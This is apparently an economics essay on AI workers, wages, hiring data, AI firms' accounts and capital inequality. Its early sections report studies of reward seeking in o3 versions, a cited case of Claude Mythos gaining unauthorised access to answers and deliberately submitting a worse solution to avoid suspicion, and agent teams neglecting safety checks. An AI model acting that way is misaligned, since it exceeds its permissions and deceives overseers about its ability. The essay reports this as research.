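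AI workers designed not to shirk would need no wage premium to deter shirking. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh argues that the difficulty would then be telling them what one wants.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying an AI's reward to writing an employment contract. No contract can cover everything, but law, custom and common sense fill in what it leaves out, so an employee told to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way. A robot rewarded only for delivered boxes may knock the vase over. Today's language models have learned that people dislike broken vases, so ignorance of custom is a smaller problem than it was in 2018, but the models may still not act on what they have learned.

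Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

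| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

During training, the effect of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to please its grader. It is weaker evidence about products on sale, because the versions studied had no safety training and the effect varied between tasks.

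Employers already have this problem with human workers. A salesperson who earns a bonus for each contract signed may sign up customers who will never pay. Employers usually respond by relying less on the bonus and more on a fixed salary, a sense of duty and the manager's opinion. Developers cannot simply drop the score in reinforcement learning, because the score shapes the model. Closer monitoring prevents shirking, but it helps here only if the monitor checks for what the employer actually wants. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

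Groups create a further difficulty. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers partners who share what they produce and cannot tell who contributed what. Suppose an extra check on the team's work would add $100 to the result, and a partner would need at least $30 to think it worth the effort. Someone working alone would make the check, but one of nine equal partners would receive only about $11 of the $100 and would leave it to the others. Holmström showed that no way of dividing the whole output among the partners solves this. One remedy is for an outsider to keep the money if the team misses its target, so that each partner would lose enough to make the effort worthwhile.

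AI agents do not share profits or save themselves effort, so they might work well in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. They asked either one agent or a team of nine copies of the same model (a project manager and eight coders) to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them.

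Teams caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. Judging by the agents' records, teams probably did worse because they tested the complete program less often, so they noticed less harm, and because they were less likely to fix the harm they did notice. The average gap across all five models was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 after adjusting for these three behaviours. The gaps were smaller on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and the same behaviours explained less of them.

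A team that catches fewer cases also spends less on treatment, so it has made a different choice, not simply done worse work. But an employer who had tested a single agent would not expect the team to choose so differently. Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The AI agents seem to neglect the extra check because it is outside the task they were given, whereas Holmström's partners neglect it because it doesn't pay them. His financial remedy therefore doesn't help AI teams, but the older management advice to put somebody in charge apparently does.

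Efficiency wages remain relevant for people, although the premium would probably shrink for most of them. In the earlier example, if AI monitoring let the employer catch a shirker one day in two instead of one day in ten, the premium would fall from $10 to $2 a day. It would fall by the same amount if dismissed workers took 100 days to find a job instead of 20. People who check the work of AI could be an exception, because it is hard to tell whether someone has read what they approve. If the employer caught a careless approval only one day in a hundred, it would need to pay a premium of $100 a day to deter carelessness, and a firm with a thousand AI workers that depended on those approvals might well pay it.

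## What the data show so far about AI replacing labour

As of late 2026, no AI does every job that people can do, so nobody can yet observe the economy that economic models of AGI describe. Economists can still study how readily firms have replaced people with machines in the past, whether AI looks any different, and how hiring and labour's share of income have changed as AI has spread.

### How easily machines have replaced people

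Economists have tried for more than sixty years to measure the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and they still disagree. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) collects 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about technical progress. The paper puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87.

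Even that may be too high. In *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019) reviewed 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. Publication bias accounts for part of this average, because researchers are less likely to publish a very low or negative estimate that looks like a mistake. After correcting for this bias and two weaknesses of method, they arrived at 0.3.

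Whenever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, labour's share of income rises as machines multiply. So if AI behaved like the average machine of the past, workers would have little to fear from more of it.

But these estimates describe how firms respond to prices when the technology stays much the same. If lorries become cheaper, a haulage firm will not buy many more of them, because each still needs a driver. An economist studying the firm would therefore find an elasticity close to zero. If a driverless lorry then goes on sale, the firm can replace every driver, which the economist could not have predicted from the earlier data.

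Bontadini and colleagues distinguish between substituting software for people within a task and substituting one task for another. Making a video of a dance, for example, takes both dancing and programming. Software might replace the programmer completely, but however cheap it becomes, the video still needs a dancer. Estimates from national data blend how easily the two kinds of substitution happen. An AGI would change the first enormously, and perhaps the second too.

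Their own estimates cover nine industries in twelve countries between 1998 and 2019, before firms had much modern AI. They found an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between capital and labour, and 0.39 between software and everything else. When they simulated the prices of computers, communications equipment and software falling by 10 per cent a year, labour's share rose. They warn that the result could reverse if AI takes over tasks that used to need human judgement.

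### An estimate for AI itself

Luduvice and Pinheiro, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimated elasticities for an economy in which AI is a separate kind of capital. They divide workers into those with a college degree and those without, and combine the inputs in steps:

| Inputs | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|
| Graduates' work and equipment | 0.24 |
| AI and the combination of graduates and equipment | 0.89 |
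| All of these together and non-graduates' work | 2.7 |

By this estimate, AI is only just a complement to graduates. Luduvice and Pinheiro assume that AI affects people without degrees only through its effect on the rest of the group, so the 2.7 does not measure how easily AI replaces them.

Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated these figures by finding the values that best fit several features of the American economy from 1963 to 2024 at once, including labour's share of income and the ratio of graduates' total pay to everyone else's. They also required the value for AI to match how much AI capital firms bought as it became cheaper, assuming that investors earn the same return on AI as on buildings. When they repeated the estimation on 500 resampled versions of the data, the elasticity for AI was mostly between 0.76 and 0.95 and never exceeded 1.

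The data on AI are much weaker than the statistics suggest. There is no long series for AI capital, so the estimate uses spending on computers and related equipment, and counts it as AI only from 2013. When Luduvice and Pinheiro moved the start of the AI era back to 1995, they again got 0.89. They take this to mean that the estimate is robust, but it could equally mean that they measured the effect of computers, since hardly any firm used AI in 1995.

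Their simulations also show why the elasticity alone does not determine what happens to graduates. Halving the price of AI raises graduates' wage advantage over other workers from 82 to 85 per cent. Doubling AI's weight in production, which they compare to AI taking over more tasks, cuts the advantage to 73 per cent. Output also falls by 1.9 per cent in the second simulation, which is hard to believe as a forecast because firms would not normally adopt a method that made them produce less. But Acemoglu and Restrepo draw the same distinction between cheaper machines and machines that take over tasks.

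### Two signals to watch

Bontadini and colleagues propose following two numbers together: the rental price of AI capital and the share of income that it earns. If r is the rental price, w is the wage and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, their model implies

AI's income ÷ total wages = constant × (w/r)^(σ − 1)

Suppose AI earns 2 per cent as much as workers do, wages stay the same, and the rental price falls by 38.5 per cent a year, which is their estimate for leading models after adjusting for quality. After five years, AI's income would depend on the elasticity as follows:

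| Elasticity between AI and labour | AI's income as a percentage of wages |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.89 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 23% |

A fall in the price of AI does not by itself show that AI is replacing people. If AI's share of income also rises, firms are probably substituting AI for labour, or AI is taking over new tasks.

So far the price has fallen quickly, but the income share has hardly moved outside the technology industry. In the United States, the share of income going to software and to research on software and AI has risen sharply since 2017, mostly in the industries that produce software, which make up about 6 per cent of the economy outside farming. In other industries the rise was modest up to 2024. Counting their payments for cloud computing makes the rise noticeably larger, but these payments cover ordinary data storage as well as AI.

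This pattern fits a low elasticity. It also fits a high elasticity with slow adoption, because the income share will lag behind the price until firms have reorganised their work to use AI well.

### Agents and job advertisements

National accounts appear late and cover whole industries, so data from individual firms can show changes sooner. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest firm-level study of AI agents so far.

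Borri and colleagues used records from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records cover about two quadrillion tokens, or roughly 2 per cent of the world's use. They counted a token as agentic if it belonged to a response that ended with the model calling another program, for example to run code or search a database. Such tokens made up 8.5 per cent of the total in September 2025 and 76.8 per cent a year later.

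OpenRouter's records do not show which companies use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred each listed company's exposure from its share price. They measured how closely its share returns followed the weekly growth in agentic tokens over 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market. A company has high exposure if its shares tended to do well in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly. They then compared exposure with 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies.

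Exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.11 per cent lower growth in a company's job advertisements over the next six months and 3.20 per cent lower growth over nine. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others.

This pattern could have another explanation. For example, investors and managers might both have been reacting to a change in a company's prospects. Borri and colleagues therefore also studied Anthropic's release of its programming agent Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Exposure measured just before the release had no clear relation to hiring in the earlier months. Over the six months after it, companies with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.73 per cent lower growth in job advertisements. After controlling for broader exposure to AI, the figure is 4.15 per cent, or about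 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,006 for the average company.

Over nine months, job advertisements grew by about 7 per cent at the quarter of companies least exposed to AI and fell by about 1 per cent at the most exposed quarter. Exposed companies had mostly stopped increasing their hiring.

The decline was concentrated in jobs for less experienced people:

| Type of job | Change in advertisements over six months, per standard deviation of exposure |
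|---|---|
| Senior | −0.4% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Not senior | −4.5% |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.5% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Up to five years' experience | −4.9% |
| Advertisement expects the use of AI tools | −0.2% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Advertisement does not mention AI tools | −5.2% |

This matches the example of the law firm that stops training juniors once AI can do their routine work. Advertised pay did not fall, but this is weak evidence that workers doing the same job kept their pay, because average advertised pay would tend to rise if companies dropped their lowest-paid vacancies.

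### What share prices can miss

A share price reflects everything investors expect to affect a company's profits. Shares might rise with the use of agents because a company can replace staff, because it sells equipment to data centres, or because investors excited about AI tend to buy that kind of share. Borri and colleagues show that more exposed companies are more likely to discuss AI agents in their official reports, but the link is modest. About 5.5 per cent of companies mentioned agents in a typical six-month period, and companies one standard deviation more exposed were 1.4 percentage points more likely to do so.

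Some of the detailed results also fit poorly with the idea that agents are replacing workers. Agents are used heavily for programming, yet the study found no clear effect among high-technology and telecommunications companies, and the largest effect was in health care. Advertisements for production and transport jobs fell by 2.8 per cent per standard deviation of exposure, about as much as those for sales and office jobs, although agents that run on a computer cannot do physical tasks such as loading a lorry. Three existing measures of how much of each occupation's work AI could perform did not consistently predict where advertisements would fall. The study's estimates are imprecise, and a company that expects agents to save money might freeze all its hiring while it works out where. The results are still consistent with a cause other than direct replacement.

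Exposure to agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, had no effect on hiring. Only the best closed models may have been good enough to replace workers. Weekly use of open-weight agents was also almost unrelated to weekly use of closed ones, with a correlation of 0.04, so at least one of the series may reflect the habits of OpenRouter's customers more than the spread of agents in general.

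The study leaves out unlisted companies and public employers, and its sample contains only about 18 per cent of the advertisements in the full database. A start-up that uses agents instead of hiring staff would not appear in it. Because the study compares companies with each other, it cannot measure how many jobs the economy has lost. If exposed companies hired fewer people and their rivals hired those people instead, the comparison would show a decline even though total employment stayed the same. If agents made every company cut hiring equally, the comparison would show no difference. Advertisements are also only a rough guide to employment, since a company needs fewer of them when fewer of its staff leave.

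### Other studies of hiring

Several studies that Borri and colleagues cite also find less hiring of young or junior workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment declined at firms that had begun recruiting people to introduce generative AI, compared with other firms.

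The evidence on total employment is less gloomy. Hampole and co-authors found that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but that much of the effect on jobs is offset because workers move to other tasks and the firms that adopt AI grow. Aghion and co-authors, cited by Luduvice and Pinheiro, found that French firms that adopted AI tended to increase employment, even in occupations that researchers had expected AI to displace. This does not prove that AI created the jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI.

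The two sets of results are compatible, because a firm can expand while hiring fewer beginners, and a beginner who cannot get a job at one firm may find a different one at another. The evidence that AI has changed who gets hired is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has reduced the number of people in work.

### Labour's share of income

If AI workers replaced people on a large scale, labour's share of income should fall, but it was already falling before modern AI. Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) reports that labour's share in American private business outside farming fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1, the growing stock of machines should have raised the share over those years, so something else must have pushed it down. Possible causes include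 automation in the strict sense, higher profit margins and competition from imports.

Prakken finds no further decline in labour's share between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. However, in early 2026 the official measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

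Part of the difference comes from taxes. The official measure divides workers' pay by the value of output including taxes such as customs duties, which go to neither workers nor owners. Suppose output is worth 100, of which workers receive 57 and the government takes 7 in such taxes. Labour's share is 57 per cent on the official measure and 61 per cent without the taxes. If higher duties raise the value of output to 102, the official share drops to 56 per cent, although workers and owners divide the rest as before. Prakken's adjustment matters because American customs duties rose steeply in this period.

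He calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" of AI agents replacing workers, but its stability up to early 2026 is weak evidence that agents were not replacing them. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI software and services brought in about $72 billion worldwide in 2025, while American GDP is about $30 trillion. Even if all of that revenue had come from the United States and every dollar had replaced a dollar of wages, labour's share would have fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from ordinary quarterly movements. Li and Bye expect the leading developers' revenue to reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and an effect on labour's share would be much easier to detect at that level.

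### Data centres and the demand for labour

AI could also lower wages without replacing workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out other investment, especially in housing and manufacturing. Data centres employ very few people for their cost, so moving investment into them reduces the demand for labour. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

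Suppose $10 billion that would have built factories employing 20,000 people instead pays for a data centre that employs 500. The other 19,500 would mostly find work elsewhere, but they would have less equipment to work with than in the factories, and more people would be competing for the same jobs. This would happen even if the data centre stood idle. While the data centre was being built, construction jobs would partly make up for the lost demand for labour.

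The argument depends on investment funds being limited. If the money for data centres came from extra saving or from abroad, the factories could still be built. The effect should be strongest where firms rely on borrowing, such as housebuilding, whereas replacement by AI should be strongest in the jobs that AI can do. If the boom ended, investment could return to housing and factories, but firms could keep using the AI workers they already had.

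Borri and colleagues found that companies whose share prices rose with the use of AI in general increased their investment by about 9 per cent more for each standard deviation of exposure, but did not clearly reduce their job advertisements. Companies whose share prices rose with the use of agents advertised fewer jobs but did not invest more. A shift in spending from staff to equipment therefore probably does not explain the drop in advertisements, although this evidence is only partial.

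Comparing companies in the same month does not test Krugman's argument, which is mostly about companies that have nothing to do with AI. If data centres push up interest rates and every company hires a little less, the comparison will not detect it. Higher interest rates and AI replacing workers could both lower labour's share of income, so a fall in the share after early 2026 would not by itself show that AI was doing people's work.

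## Who receives the income that AI workers earn

If AI workers took over people's jobs, the wages that firms no longer paid would become somebody else's gain. The owners of the AI could keep them as profit, the makers of its chips could charge more, or customers could pay less. Who gets how much would depend mostly on who faces competition.

### Dividing an hour's pay

Suppose a human accountant charges clients $40 an hour and AI can do the same work for $4. Of this, $2 pays for chips, $1 for the data centre and its power, and $1 for the developer's model, and each amount includes an ordinary return on investment. The other $36 could end up almost anywhere. Leaving aside the accounting firm's own costs, the $40 might divide like this:

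| Situation | Chip maker | Data-centre owner | Model developer | Accounting firm | Saved by clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition at every stage | $2 | $1 | $1 | $0 | $36 |
| Too few chips | $38 | $1 | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Best model needs a third of the computing that its nearest rival needs | $2 | $1 | $7 | $0 | $30 |
| Only a few licensed firms may sign accounts | $2 | $1 | $1 | $36 | $0 |

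When chips are scarce, buyers outbid each other until an hour of AI work costs as much as an hour of human work. In the third row, the rival model costs $10 an hour to supply ($9 for computing and $1 for the model), so the leading developer can charge just under $10. The licensed firms keep their $36 only as long as they don't undercut one another.

These advantages tend to fade. Rival developers catch up, and high profits on chips pay for new factories, though these take years to build. An accounting firm that adopts AI early loses its extra profit once competitors adopt it too. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), an essay on AI and inequality, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually received only a small share of the profits. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought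 and sold the goods that trains carried.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Most of its revenue comes from selling tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so the accounts are a reasonable guide to where the money goes after a customer pays for an AI worker.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). For every $100 from customers, about $48 went on compute and $43 on everything else, leaving $8 of operating profit. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, so much of the $48 probably passed through the data-centre owners to the chip makers.

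Anthropic then needed more compute than it had booked. Its revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but its operating expenses rose by more, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). According to the November filing, the resulting loss came mainly from two items (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). One was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under long contracts. The other was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which is unrelated to the cost of AI work.

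The owners of scarce compute had therefore captured part of what Anthropic's models earned, as in the second row of the table. Customers also gained a little, because lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Excluding the donations and share-based pay, Anthropic still made an operating profit, but Nolan reports that its margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

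Anthropic has tried to avoid these prices by reserving compute far in advance. MarketWatch puts its commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The last payments are due by 2045. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third of the total, and that the deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion.

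Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value. However, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If there were a glut of AI workers, customers would pay low prices, suppliers would still collect their money for as long as Anthropic could pay, and Anthropic's shareholders would bear the loss.

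Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) had become more valuable. That part of the loss was a gain for the noteholders. Their gain reflects what they expect AI to earn in future rather than what it has earned so far.

Other companies also have a right to part of the future profits. Anthropic's non-voting shares are held mainly by "strategic business partners", according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and carry the same right to profits as the shares on sale to the public. A partner that also supplied compute would earn money from Claude both as a supplier and as a shareholder.

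An AI company's accounts cannot show how much its customers gain. If a firm spends $100 on tokens and saves $300 in wages, the AI company records only the $100 in revenue.

### How wealth used to limit itself

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

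Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital accumulation used to correct itself by lowering returns and raising wages. In the earlier example with 100 workers and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, quadrupling the number of machines cut the owners' total income from 50 to 32 and raised the workers' from 50 to 128.

Piketty's theory needs an elasticity above 1, but most historical estimates are lower. Trammell and Patel say his evidence is that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when both countries had relatively little capital. An elasticity below 1 would have raised that share. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reverses when housing is left out and depreciation and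 prices are properly accounted for.

### How AI could remove the limit

Once machines can do all the work, adding more machines no longer requires more workers. Trammell and Patel argue that the machines' owners could then keep investing without driving down the return, until nearly all income went to capital. They accept that some jobs might remain and that wages might even be very high. For their argument, it is enough that every product has a machine-made alternative so similar that buyers don't shift their spending to the human-made version as the machine-made one gets cheaper. This condition might fail if Imas is right about the relational sector.

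In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks it is too hasty to conclude from a rising capital share that the share will reach 100 per cent. He explains that people stop adding machines when the return no longer covers depreciation and the reward they want for waiting to spend their money. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year and that savers might want another 3 per cent, so capital could grow without limit only if a new machine always earned more than 33 per cent of its price a year.

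In the earlier production function, with an elasticity of 2, the output from one more machine falls as machines multiply, but never below 0.25 a year. If a machine costs 1 and has to earn 0.33 a year, investment stops at about ten machines per worker. Labour's share is then 24 per cent, and the wage has risen from 0.50 to 1.03. If machines lost only 10 per cent of their value each year, they would have to earn 0.13. Because this is less than 0.25, investment would never stop, and labour's share would shrink towards zero.

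But Albrecht's calculation includes the value that existing machines lose to progress and omits the fall in the price of new ones. If the price of an equally good machine fell by 27 per cent in a year, from 1 to 0.73, the same 0.25 of output would be a return of 34 per cent, which is above his hurdle rate. After another year of falling prices, the return would be well above it. If progress stopped instead, machines would lose value only through wear, and the hurdle rate would fall. Obsolescence alone is therefore unlikely to preserve labour's share. A shortage of land, which Albrecht also mentions, is a much better reason to expect returns to fall, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model.

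Labour's share of income could stay well above zero for a long time, and most people alive during that period would still depend on wages.

### Who owns the capital

If most income came from capital, the distribution of income would follow the distribution of wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel report an American Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

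Income would become more unequal than wealth is today if the rich owned the kinds of capital that AI makes more productive. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house does nothing to help produce chips or robots. Shares in companies do represent such capital, and their Gini coefficient is above 0.9. The table divides income in proportion to American households' holdings of public shares in 2023, on the assumption that average income has risen tenfold:

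| Group | Share of all public shares | Average income (today's overall average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 540 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 43 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.2 |

The economy could become ten times as rich while the poorer half of people live on a fifth of today's average income, before taxes and benefits. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

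### Narrower wages, wider wealth

AI could make wealth more unequal long before it could do every job, even while wages became more equal. The IMF study *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) found this in a model of the British economy. Around 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th. If AI replaces people in these occupations, it reduces high wages most. But high earners also own the most shares, so they gain most when returns on capital rise.

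| | Change in Gini coefficient for wages | Change in Gini coefficient for wealth |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.017 | +0.072 |
| Earlier automation of routine work | +0.021 | +0.069 |

Rockall and colleagues' result for wages is less certain than their result for wealth. AI seems to help people in many well-paid jobs more than it replaces them. When they allow for this, high earners lose less, low earners gain less, and wage inequality may not shrink at all, though wealth inequality still rises clearly. They assume that AI affects about as much work as earlier automation did, which is a much less drastic change than AGI would bring.

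### Two savers over fifty years

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow because people save at different rates and earn different returns. Unequal starting wealth would not be enough to make it grow. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, and faced the same taxes and luck, each person's share of wealth would stay the same.

Suppose Ada and Ben each start with $100,000 and Ben reinvests everything he earns on it. After fifty years, ignoring taxes and inflation, they would have:

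| Case | Ada | Ben | Ben's wealth compared with Ada's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 5% a year and reinvest it all | $1.15 million | $1.15 million | Equal |
| Ben earns 8%, Ada 5% | $1.15 million | $4.69 million | 4.1 times |
| The same, but Ada spends half her return | $0.34 million | $4.69 million | 13.6 times |
| Ben earns 8%, Ada 5%, and Ada also saves $10,000 a year from her wages | $3.24 million | $4.69 million | 1.4 times |

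The last row shows one way people with little capital can catch up today. Ada would lose this chance if her work became worthless. Similarly, young people now build wealth by saving from their pay, but in a fully automated economy they would have to wait for gifts or inheritances from older generations. Trammell and Patel add that a family that spent its fortune could almost never rebuild it.

Higher returns would make saving habits matter more. At a 5 per cent return, someone who reinvests everything ends up 3.3 times as rich after fifty years as someone who spends half the return. At 20 per cent, which might be possible if robots built robots, they would end up 78 times as rich.

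Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. Suppose an investment triples the stake or loses all of it, with equal chances. Anyone who bets their whole fortune each time has an expected gain of 50 per cent per round, but less than a one in a thousand chance of having anything left after ten rounds. Someone who always bets a quarter of what they have can expect their wealth to grow by about 6 per cent per round over the long run. A quarter is the share given by the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who started rich, saved most and roughly followed this rule when investing.

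### Whether the rich would keep earning more

Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep earning higher returns because young companies often grow fastest before the public can buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They attribute this to more of a firm's value now lying in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, so that large investors, who can investigate it, offer more for the firm's shares than small ones do. They accept that AI might reverse the trend by making such firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

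Events since then weaken their example, though not the whole argument. They wrote that Americans could not hold leading private AI companies directly in their pension accounts, but SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares on offer for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Index funds and pension accounts could soon hold them too (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

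A fifth of $81.3 billion is about $16 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of a company that Tully expected investors to value at $1.8 to $2.0 trillion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in the year before the public could buy shares. Small investors can share in any later growth, but the founders, employees and private investors already had most of the earlier gain.

### Poor countries

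For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' underused labour, which becomes much more productive when firms bring in modern equipment and methods. Following Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, they argue that this advantage disappears when capital can replace labour.

Suppose factory work costs $30 an hour in a rich country and $3 in a poor one. A manufacturer that moves production saves $27 an hour, which can easily pay for shipping and training. If a robot with an AI worker can do the job for $3.75 anywhere, moving saves only 75 cents an hour, and the factory may as well stay near its customers. The poor country loses the wages and the skills its people would have learned in the factory.

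Some poor countries have oil, metals or sunny land that an automated economy would need. But natural resources earn only around 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. A data centre built to use cheap energy would bring the country little beyond rent and taxes if foreigners owned it and it employed almost nobody.

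Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. People in poor countries could still become better off as customers. A village without a doctor might gain more from cheap medical advice than a city with plenty of doctors, but the village would still need something to sell to pay for the advice.

### Who would bear a tax on capital

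Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global progressive tax on capital. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it. If savers require a certain after-tax return, they invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it, which leaves workers with less equipment.

In the example where machines have to earn 0.33, a 10 per cent tax on their earnings raises this to 0.37. The number of machines per worker falls from almost ten to fewer than five, and the wage falls from 1.03 to 0.79. The tax raises 0.17 per worker, so workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all of it. Agreement between governments would not prevent this, because even if savers could not avoid the tax by moving their money abroad, they could still respond by consuming more.

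In the IMF model, a 15 per cent tax on capital reduces the Gini coefficient for wealth by 0.037, but cuts output by 26.9 per cent and average wages by 11.8 per cent.

Albrecht's objection is strong as long as wages make up much of people's income. It is weaker in the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, where people earn so little from work that the tax revenue would be worth far more to them than any wages they lost. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more in that economy than it would today.

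### Whether people would keep what they own

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the essay's assumptions lead to extreme inequality but thinks several of them are implausible. These include the assumptions that people will keep owning most capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it when AI thinks far better than they do, and that everyone will respect property rights however large the holdings become.

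Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet stay under human control and 2025 property law. He thinks a loss of control is more realistic. If AI did bring abundance, he would expect people's idea of property to change considerably. Property law has changed in this way before, when emancipation abolished one of the largest forms of wealth in the United States, but that took a civil war. Trammell and Patel expect owners to use trusts and other commitments to protect their fortunes for longer.

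Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would matter much if everyone were rich. In the table of shareholdings, if a 10 per cent tax on all income did not reduce output, dividing the revenue equally would raise the poorer half's income from 0.2 to about 1.2 times today's average. The richest 1 per cent would still have 487 times today's average. Mowshowitz would accept an arrangement like this, but he worries that great wealth turns into political power.

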